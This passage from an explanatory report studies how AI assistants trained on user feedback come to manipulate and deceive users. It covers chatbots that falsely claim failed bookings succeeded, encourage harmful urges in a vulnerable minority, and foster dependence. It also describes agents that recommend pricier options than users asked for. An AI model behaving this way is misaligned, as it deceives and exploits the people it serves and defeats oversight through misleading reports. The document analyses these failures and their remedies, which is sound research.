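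Disagreement between signals can also reveal a problem. The reward model trained on user traffic favoured version 12, but a second one trained on internal traffic preferred the new answers only 43.7% of the time. The *CharacterFlywheel* team now treats such a gap as a warning of overfitting and aims to keep the preference rate below 65%. Adding more reactions from the same users is less likely to expose a disagreement than adding a fresh price search, because keeping a booking, tapping a heart and coming back all depend on what the user has noticed, and the search does not.

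## Keeping the assistant from changing the user to earn reward

A fresh price search can show whether a booking was a good deal only if the user still wants what she wanted at the start. An assistant that deals with her every day may change what she wants, and a change the assistant causes is called a preference shift. If the reward is based on her later behaviour, a preference shift that makes her easier to please raises the reward, just as a better booking would.

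An assistant can learn to change its user to earn reward even if nobody designs it to. What the assistant does today affects the user's state of mind when she gives feedback next week, so once training counts reward over several sessions, changing her is one way to get a higher reward.

### How far ahead the reward looks

In a hypothetical case, an assistant handles a man's household paperwork for two months. Each month it earns a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the more he uses it and the less he complains. If it files everything where he can find it, it earns 0.6 each month. If it instead keeps the records in a form that only it can search, he is annoyed at first and it earns 0.5 in the first month. By the second month he can't find a bill without asking it, so he asks about everything and it earns 0.9.

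If training counts one month at a time, the learner helps the user honestly, because that earns 0.6 and fostering dependence earns 0.5. Counting both months together leads it to foster dependence instead, which earns 1.4, compared with 1.2 for honest help. The number of rounds that training counts together is called the horizon, and this example seems to favour a short one.

But a short horizon also leaves out harm that arrives later. Suppose the assistant can tell the user that his tax return looks perfect, which earns a reward of 0.7 this month and 0.3 the next, when the tax office writes to him.

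| Strategy | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fostering dependence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Flattery | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The one-month learner now flatters him, and the two-month learner still fosters dependence. Giving the second month a partial weight $\gamma$ never makes honest help the best choice. Dependence beats honest help when $0.5+0.9\gamma>0.6+0.6\gamma$, which means $\gamma>1/3$, and flattery beats it when $\gamma<1/3$. If flattery earned only 0.65 in the first month, honest help would win for weights between 1/6 and 1/3, but the developer would have to know that range.

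Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a person with two possible states of mind and an action that moves him permanently from one to the other. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, every optimal policy takes the action when the horizon is long enough. The gain continues in every later round, so it eventually outweighs any initial loss. In the paperwork case, the loss is 0.1 once and the gain is 0.3 a month.

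Carroll and colleagues also describe a case where a longer horizon helps. Clickbait raises engagement today but erodes trust later, so only a recommender with a short horizon has an incentive to promote it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon alone can't reliably remove every incentive to influence people.

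### How a short horizon can become a long one

A developer who wants a system to optimize over a short horizon may not get one that does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can improve its score by predicting better or by acquiring an audience that is easier to predict. Inflammatory articles might make the audience more predictable by attracting people with extreme views and driving moderates away. The recommender could also change the interests of the people who stay.

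Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built simple tests to find out what makes a learner act on a hidden incentive. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, because each adjustment reduces only the current error.

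They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now made the bad guess, even though the measure of performance had not changed. Learners that happened to guess high had easier predictions to make afterwards, so they tended to score better at the last step of each period, and that score determined which ones were copied. In a second test, some learners that were supposed to optimize only for immediate reward still acted to increase later reward.

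In a simulated news recommender, the same selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. By design, recommendations in Krueger and colleagues' simulation always changed users to some extent, so the result is about how much drift the selection added.

Companies do something similar when they train a chatbot on single replies and then release whichever version brings more people back. Although the training has a horizon of one turn, companies compare the versions over days or weeks, so a version that happens to foster dependence would do well. Choosing among a handful of versions influences the chatbot much less than training does, but it happens with every release.

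Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Training on approval from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the approval of users played by other language models, to see what it would learn. This was an early result on a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations.

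In each round of training, the chatbot talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers kept the conversations with especially high or low ratings, as a company might keep those with a thumbs up or down. They then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated this with each new version of the chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four groups, all written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

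| Setting | The user's situation | What pleased the user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the risks |
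| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The booking results are the most relevant to a personal assistant. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. The chatbot learned to respond to errors by saying it had made the booking. Sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

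These conversations had only one or two turns, so the experiment demonstrates the short-horizon fault. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's values. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach deception, but only indirect evidence that it would teach an assistant to change users' preferences.

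### Why a vulnerable 2% is enough

Giving every user the same weakness would be unrealistic, especially in the therapy setting, where many people would welcome a hard truth. Williams and colleagues divided the simulated patients into two groups: those whose background text implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and those whose text implied independence, who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of patients were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. It did so even without any mention of gullibility in the text, as long as something distinguished these patients from the rest.

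A small calculation shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose honest advice earns 0.5 from everybody, while harmful encouragement earns 1 from vulnerable users and 0 from the rest. A chatbot that can't tell users apart averages 0.5 with honesty and 0.02 with encouragement, so it stays honest. One that can tell them apart does best by encouraging only the vulnerable users, for an average of

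$$0.98\times0.5+0.02\times1=0.51.$$

In the standard training formula given earlier, the best policy depends on the rewards within each situation, not on how common the situation is, though rarity can slow learning. The developer sees average approval rise from 0.50 to 0.51, which looks like a slight improvement. The section on testing covers how to sample for such rare harms. A personal assistant can tell users apart more easily than this chatbot could, because it can read their mail.

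### What the countermeasures did

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting much, though they improved the chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem, because approval training often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as the original model's.

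A second countermeasure used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that training never rewarded them. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried counting vetoed conversations as failures instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The reward still favoured any way of not admitting the error, and GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising steering than lying.

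When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but a developer still can't take a stated concern for the user as evidence that the chatbot treats the user well.

The basic result also held for Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The weak point is the feedback, which Williams and colleagues say doesn't represent real users in every setting. They find it plausible for small minorities of users, but they call the advice setting unrealistic. The booking setting needs the fewest assumptions, because hardly any user can see whether a booking tool has failed. Someone who gives a false confirmation a thumbs up may not learn that the booking failed until she reaches the airport.

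### Evidence from real people

Later studies have tested parts of this process with real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping adviser on immediate ratings from simulated customers, then tested it on people. Two hundred participants were each given a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and used either this adviser or one trained by a method described below. Those who used the first adviser rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average at first, but 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Their regret rate was 64%. Real people therefore approved of misleading advice until they saw its results, although they had little at stake because the requirements were assigned and the replies were written in advance.

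People may also prefer an adviser that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and reported more trust in AI. The researchers did not train a model on those ratings, but doing so would have favoured the falsehoods. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part, so newer models may start out safer than the small Llama model did.

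In a live trial, Meta trained a chatbot using heart reactions from real users. The visible results were much milder than anything in the simulated therapy sessions. But the trial compared averages over large groups, so it could easily have missed an effect confined to a few users.

### Whose preferences should count when they change

To forbid harmful influence, a designer has to say which changes in a person are harmful. The assistance game described earlier avoids the question by giving the person a single $\theta$, the thing he cares about, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ vary. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in state $\theta_t$ (his tastes, beliefs and mood), and the assistant's action $a_t$ affects both:

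$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Every $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can have one score from the man he was and another from the man he has become. Write $R_\theta(t)$ for the score that the man in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The designer must choose whose scores to add up over the $H$ steps:

$$\text{initial: }\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t),\qquad \text{current: }\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t),\qquad \text{final: }\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t).$$

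In the paperwork case, suppose the man would at first give a month of dependence only 0.2, but would later look back and give both months 0.9. Honest help doesn't change him, so it scores 1.2 under every rule.

| Preferences that count | Honest help | Fostering dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Current | 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Final | 1.2 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

Only his initial preferences favour honest help, so judging by them seems right in that case. The same numbers also fit a case where it seems wrong. In this one, he has asked the assistant to translate messages from his Spanish in-laws, which earns 0.6 a month. The assistant could instead coax him into learning Spanish. The first month is tiresome and earns 0.5. In the second, he enjoys talking to them himself and gives it 0.9, though beforehand he would have expected to hate it and given it 0.2. Judging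 by his initial preferences would block a change that he and most other people would call good. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to argue that changing the story can reverse our judgement of the influence while the mathematics stays the same.

Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences can also lock the user into those preferences. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot's reward model captures a client's views at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them. The rule also doesn't always prevent the assistant from changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that optimizes for his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps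 him there, unhappy.

If an assistant is rewarded according to the user's preferences at each moment, it can earn more by changing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He gives the first one he is shown -100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives every later one 100 points, so the total is positive from the third showing onwards. Recommenders that learn from clicks use a similar rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

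Judging the assistant by the user's final preferences gives it the most freedom to change the user, because the user's earlier objections no longer count. In Bob's case, the assistant benefits from manipulating him from the first step. Final preferences still seem attractive because people often judge better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues see ordinary training on human ratings as similar to this rule. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone and concealment can influence the rater before they judge it.

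They examine five other rules, including one that treats a single version of the person as the authority, which is close to asking what he would endorse on reflection. This rule requires deciding which version is the right one, and serving that version can still lead the assistant to turn him into someone else, as with the poet. The most cautious rule allows only conduct that every version of the person would prefer to having no assistant. Since any version can veto, doing nothing is often the only option left.

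Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the preferences of every version of the user and how actions change them, so better data wouldn't remove these conflicts. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. People who help others often have permission to influence them. A man who has said he wants to learn Spanish has given permission for the lessons but not for the hidden filing system, and his monthly scores could not distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't explicitly represent such preferences about being influenced.

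### Ignoring reward that comes through the user's changed state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to make sure that the assistant gains nothing by changing users' preferences, without deciding which preferences are desirable. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and users' preferences are a leading example. Their objective credits an action only for effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

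To calculate the credit for an action $a$, the developer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and predicts how the user's state $z$ would have developed after it. The action then gets the reward it would have earned with the user in that state:

$$\text{credit}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\;z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward. In the paperwork case, let honest help be the default. The second month of the hidden filing system earned 0.9 only because the man had become dependent. If an independent man would have given it 0.5, the credit is $0.5+0.5=1.0$, less than the 1.2 for honest help, and the two-month learner no longer has a reason to make him dependent.

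To use this method, the developer must say which parts of the user are delicate, choose a sensible default, and have a causal model of how the reward depends on the user's state. Experiments can't supply all of that model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify the relevant effects beyond a single step, because no user both goes through the hidden filing system and remains the person he would have been without it.

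Choosing what counts as delicate is especially awkward in the case of an assistant. If the user's beliefs count, the assistant gains nothing from a false booking confirmation, which pleases her only by giving her a false belief. But it also gets no credit for telling her about a cheaper hotel, because that works through her beliefs too. If beliefs don't count, the assistant can again earn reward by lying.

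The method also does nothing about accidental harm. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the delicate state is stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this way, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Practical skills may be less stable, since someone who hasn't dealt with a bill for three years may forget how, even if the assistant never had anything to gain from it.

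### Penalising preference shifts

A more direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the user changes. In a simple version, the assistant maximises

$$\sum_t \Big(r_t-\lambda\, d(\theta_t,\theta_t^{0})\Big),$$

where $\theta_t^{0}$ stands for the preferences the user would have had by then without the assistant, $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If fostering dependence incurs a total penalty above 0.2, its score falls below 1.2 and honest help wins. The same penalty would stop the Spanish lessons.

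This remedy needs a measure of the user's preferences, which the developer can infer only from ambiguous behaviour, and a forecast of how they would have changed without the assistant. A randomly chosen group without the assistant lets the developer forecast the change for the average user, but not for any one person. The developer could avoid forecasting by measuring change from the user's starting preferences, but the assistant would then have a reason to keep him as he was, even if his friends were changing his mind with good arguments. Krueger and colleagues warn that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and is often better.

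Carroll and colleagues examine two related rules. The first judges the assistant by the preferences the person would have developed naturally, as earlier work by several of the same researchers did for recommenders. An assistant following this rule would not help people develop better preferences than those, and it can still push the would-be poet into poetry. The second rule forbids the assistant from changing how the person's preferences would naturally develop, and in most of their examples it permits only inaction.

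### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues address the short-horizon fault. A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating her own forecast of how things will turn out, and the adviser can make that forecast more favorable without improving the outcome. They therefore delay the rating until after the user decides what to buy and a model of the world simulates what happens next, such as her finding out whether the television has 8K resolution. The user, or a model in her place, then rates the advice based on that outcome. Simulation avoids the long wait and the ethical problem of letting real people suffer from bad advice.

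The main test used a simulated shop with three products at a time, each with a price and eight features that only the adviser could see. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gave 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the value to customers fell below zero. The adviser had learned to claim features that products lacked. With ratings after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and value rose together.

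In the test with 200 people, the adviser trained this way received a rating of 3.69 out of 5 at first and 3.71 after the outcome. Its regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for the other adviser, and its average value to the customer was 0.43, compared with −0.16. The other adviser's immediate rating was 3.74, so the immediate ratings revealed almost nothing about these differences.

The simulation can make mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the adviser said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input, so that a false claim about the television can't influence the simulated television. The simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear, which for the man's tax return means until the letter arrives.

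The method also assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay the same, so it corrects false beliefs but not preference shifts. If the developer simulates the second month of the hidden filing system, the man, who now depends on the assistant, still gives it 0.9. His later rating reflects his final preferences, so it has the defect that Carroll and colleagues describe. Judging the simulated outcome by his initial preferences instead would rule out the Spanish lessons again. Preference shifts hardly matter for a hotel or a television, because tastes are unlikely to change between the purchase and the result. For such purchases, delayed feedback looks like the most practical of the remedies.

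### How far an assistant can move people

How much effort these remedies deserve depends on how easily an assistant can change someone. AI systems are already very persuasive in open argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and almost three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster.

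Covert influence over a longer time is closer to what an assistant might learn. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

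This is the best evidence here against the most alarming possibility, that an assistant could gradually reshape its user's convictions without being noticed. It also fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the large effects found in studies haven't shown up in the world. Velez and colleagues reason that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy.

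That reasoning is less reassuring about shopping, where the user starts the conversation by asking which hotel to book. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a single session with a persuasive assistant nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored title. An opinion on economic policy may also be harder to change than a choice between two hotels, because people hear about the policy from many other sources.

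The experiment also tested a chatbot instructed to persuade, not one trained with rewards for whatever worked. It didn't measure what happens when a system learns over months which approach suits which person, and an assistant may even keep notes on which nudges work, as Muse does. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so the amount of persuasion depended on what people talked about. The result is also an average, so a shift of 1 point could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that 5% of people moved by 20 points and the rest not at all.

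An assistant can change what people do as well as their opinions. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans talked to an AI assistant about inflation and their finances for up to five minutes. It generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics stayed largely the same. A survey of their beliefs would therefore have found little effect.

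## Updating the objective as the assistant learns its user

People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with their assistant. They move house, get a pay rise, fall ill or stop liking aisle seats, so an assistant has to keep revising its user model. The revisions should change its estimate of what the user wants but not the rule for acting on that estimate, as in the assistance game described earlier. In a real product the two are easy to confuse. For example, an assistant that learns a user can afford something may treat that as permission to spend her money.

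### Notes, inferences and changed parameters

An assistant can start acting differently for one user because it has written notes about her, it infers something from her connected accounts during a task, or a developer has trained the model on her behaviour.

| | Notes in memory | Inference from connected accounts | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can alter | What the model reads before it acts | The same, but worked out afresh for each task | How the model responds to anything it reads, possibly for other users too |
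| How to inspect it | Read the notes | Check which messages and records the assistant opened | Test the model's behaviour |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the note and any copies | Disconnect the account, and delete notes already made from it | Go back to an earlier version, or remove an add-on trained for that user |

Notes are the easiest to check. According to *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), deployed agents increasingly keep their long-term memory in folders of Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks), which they read, rewrite and reorganise themselves. Researchers had done little to test whether an agent can keep these folders in order as notes pile up, contradict one another and go out of date.

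An assistant's inferences about its user may leave no record. While looking for a flight confirmation, an assistant can open a pension statement, conclude that the user is rich, and choose a more expensive seat. Unless it writes that conclusion down, the log will show that it opened the statement but not what it concluded.

The risks of learning about a user depend on how the assistant gets the information as well as where the information ends up. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers a user's traits from what she says and does. Explicit ratings do more to reinforce selection bias, and they take effort to give.

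### Coco and the timing of help

The same feedback can change either the notes or the parameters, and one research system allows a direct comparison. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and learns when she wants to be offered help. Its Observer reads recent screenshots and a summary of earlier activity. It writes down what she is doing, what she probably wants and why help would or wouldn't be welcome, then decides whether to offer it. A second agent does the work.

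The Observer's decision to make an offer scores 1 if the user accepts and 0 if she rejects it. From these scores alone, Coco could learn to say nothing, because an assistant that makes no offers gets no rejections. So the model also searches the record for moments when she repeated the same operation, got stuck or called for AI herself, and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these moments are possible opportunities to help, not confirmed wishes.

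For each mistake, the model writes the decision it should have made. One version of Coco turns these corrected examples into short written rules in the Observer's prompt. The other uses them to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

The researchers compared the versions on recorded computer sessions, with another model playing users of four types. Their measure was the F1 score,

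$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts welcome offers, $FP$ unwelcome ones and $FN$ the times Coco stayed silent when the user wanted help. On Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, the written rules raised the average from 0.19 to 0.48, and the adapter raised it to 0.46. On one of the two other models, the adapter did slightly better than the rules. At least for this task, then, a developer can get most of the benefit from rules that a user can read and delete.

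The average improvement was not spread evenly across users. With the written rules on Qwen-3.5-9B, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for the "automation first" user and from 0.14 to 0.81 for an "eager hands-on" user. It stayed at 0.39 for the "learning-oriented" user, who wanted help only when stuck. The false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 25%, which Shao and colleagues describe as a slight increase. Coco had learned to speak up more often, which suits people who want a lot of help.

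Ten people then used the version with written rules for a week on their own work. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six people scored zero because Coco had made no offer they found helpful. One researcher also examined the rules Coco had written for them. By the second day, a visible "TODO" was a cue to offer help. By the fifth, Coco was to help while the user was filling in a TODO, but stay silent while the user scrolled through the document to check it.

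The study had no comparison group, and a higher score can also mean that people grew more willing to accept offers. A user's week may also be unusual. If she dismisses every offer because of a Friday deadline, Coco may learn that she dislikes help. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation can overfit to passing behaviour or reinforce bad habits, and recommend controls that let users inspect, edit, correct or reset what the assistant has learned.

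### What Muse's instructions tell it to record

Muse's record is much broader than Coco's. Harry Booth examined Muse's internal instructions in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, 2026). Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on the people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover how they met, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

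Muse's instructions are to infer users' goals, including those they "have not said out loud", and to identify which prompts work on each user. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Each night, Muse analyses the day's conversations. It is also supposed to strengthen its relationship with the user by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases.

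Muse agents on many virtual machines are also instructed to "teach each other through shared lessons" from their users, after removing names and other identifying details. The lessons can include when nudges are most persuasive. If a user deletes a note about herself, she can't easily withdraw a lesson Muse has already drawn from it, because nothing in the lesson identifies her.

Meta didn't dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to people, including information they choose to share about others, to be helpful. The company said it uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one virtual machine to another. Meta also says it doesn't share conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems.

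Users can read all this in Muse's file browser or ask for a copy. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), a developer describes receiving 6.8 gigabytes of files. One, MEMORY.md, is a short list of facts, preferences and commitments, and a folder beside it holds dated notes. David Singleton of Meta wrote that the company wants people to be able to see these files. This is more openness than most recommendation systems offer, although TIME doubts that most users know about it.

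The files are instructions and memory, and they don't prove anything about how Meta trained the model. An instruction to find out which nudges work doesn't show that the model was rewarded when a nudge worked, or what the nudges are for. Muse could use the finding about 10 p.m. to remind someone to take her medicine, or to sell her headphones when she is least likely to think about her budget. To find out how Muse uses it, an assessor would need Muse's logs of what it suggested and what happened next.

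An assistant needs to be particularly careful with goals that its user has never stated, because she has had no chance to correct them. If she seems to be planning a move, offering to compare removal firms could save her a lot of trouble. The assistant can reasonably make such a suggestion, but it needs her agreement before it spends money, writes to anyone or tells a third party about the goal.

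### The same request at different prices

An assistant's guess about what a user can afford can change what it buys for her, even when she has said nothing about money. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 325,000 trials with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science, each from a fixed catalogue of 200 options.

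The 32 invented users, all called Alex, had different combinations of five attributes with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The requests came in four versions: no stated preference, the cheapest option, the best option, or a firm limit such as $200. Depending on the condition, the agent had no information about the user, could look up the attributes with a tool, or could read some or all of ten emails.

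Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers took the average price. Their measure is

$$\Delta=\bar P_{\text{rich}}-\bar P_{\text{poor}},$$

the average for the 16 users with high net worth minus the average for the 16 in financial trouble. Both groups made the same requests and had the same catalogue at the same prices, so the gap comes from what the agent chose to recommend. These are the gaps when the agent could look up all five attributes:

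| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
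| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

The dashes mark cases where the model invented options or prices too often for a reliable result. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain with reliable results. Larger models were not consistently better, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall.

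The figures are averages over all four versions of the request, two of which ask for a low price or set a limit, so the gap is probably larger for someone who just says "Find me a flight".

For flights and insurance, agents with information about the user moved rich users up in price more than they moved poor users down. Compared with an agent that had no such information, the average flight was $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. Insurance plans were $172 a month more expensive for rich users but only $14 cheaper for poor ones, and the $14 reduction could be due to chance. For doctoral programmes, agents instead moved poorer users down more than they moved richer users up.

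Twelve of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials, although the request didn't require it. Retrieving this information doesn't necessarily affect the recommendation. GPT-5-nano looked up the finances in 87% of trials, but its flight gap was only $13.

When the inbox replaced the lookup tool, the average flight gap fell to about a third of its previous size. The gap was sometimes larger when the agents read fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from $248 after two emails to $59 after all ten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from $175 to $91. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97% of the two-email trials, so it presumably had little other information to use. When the agents saw only subject lines, no model had a significant gap.

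### When users asked for the cheapest

In the paper's opening example, a user asks for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent that knows nothing about him recommends a $91 economy ticket, while one that has found three emails about finance recommends a $601 business-class seat, even though the $91 ticket is still on sale.

Models differed a lot in how closely they followed a request for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users who made this request and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so those two models mostly followed the request. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything against price. Giving a limit in dollars worked better than asking for the cheapest flight, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

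Withholding information worked only when the right information was withheld. With finances blocked, every model's flight gap was between −$11 and $17. But blocking employment raised the insurance gap from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5, from $217 to $246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the attributes overlap, so an agent without one relies more on the others. A user who hides her job title may therefore feel protected while the assistant infers her wealth from her pension statement.

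Priyanshu and colleagues caution that the gap alone doesn't show harm, since a rich traveller may well prefer a better cabin and a poor one may be glad of cheap options. The richer users' insurance plans also tended to have lower deductibles and wider cover. The study recorded the prices and make-up of the recommendations, but not how well they suited users. The clear failures are the cases where the user asked for the cheapest option and the agent substituted a more expensive one.

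The users were also synthetic, and either clearly rich or clearly poor. Each conversation had a single request, a neutral system prompt and no memory of earlier sessions. A product might do better if it had an explicit instruction not to profile its users, or worse if it had accumulated a year of notes about them.

### "Cheapest" as evidence and as a constraint

The word "cheapest" can enter an assistant's decision in two ways. Suppose the assistant scores each seat by its comfort minus its price, converted into points:

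$$\text{score}=c-w\,p,$$

where $c$ is comfort, $p$ is the price in dollars and $w$ is the number of points that a dollar costs this user. The business seat offers 60 more points of comfort than the economy seat and costs $510 more. For a user whom the assistant takes to be rich, let $w$ be 0.1. The extra price costs $510\times0.1=51$ points, so business class wins by 9. For a user with $w=0.3$, it costs 153 points, and business class loses by 93.

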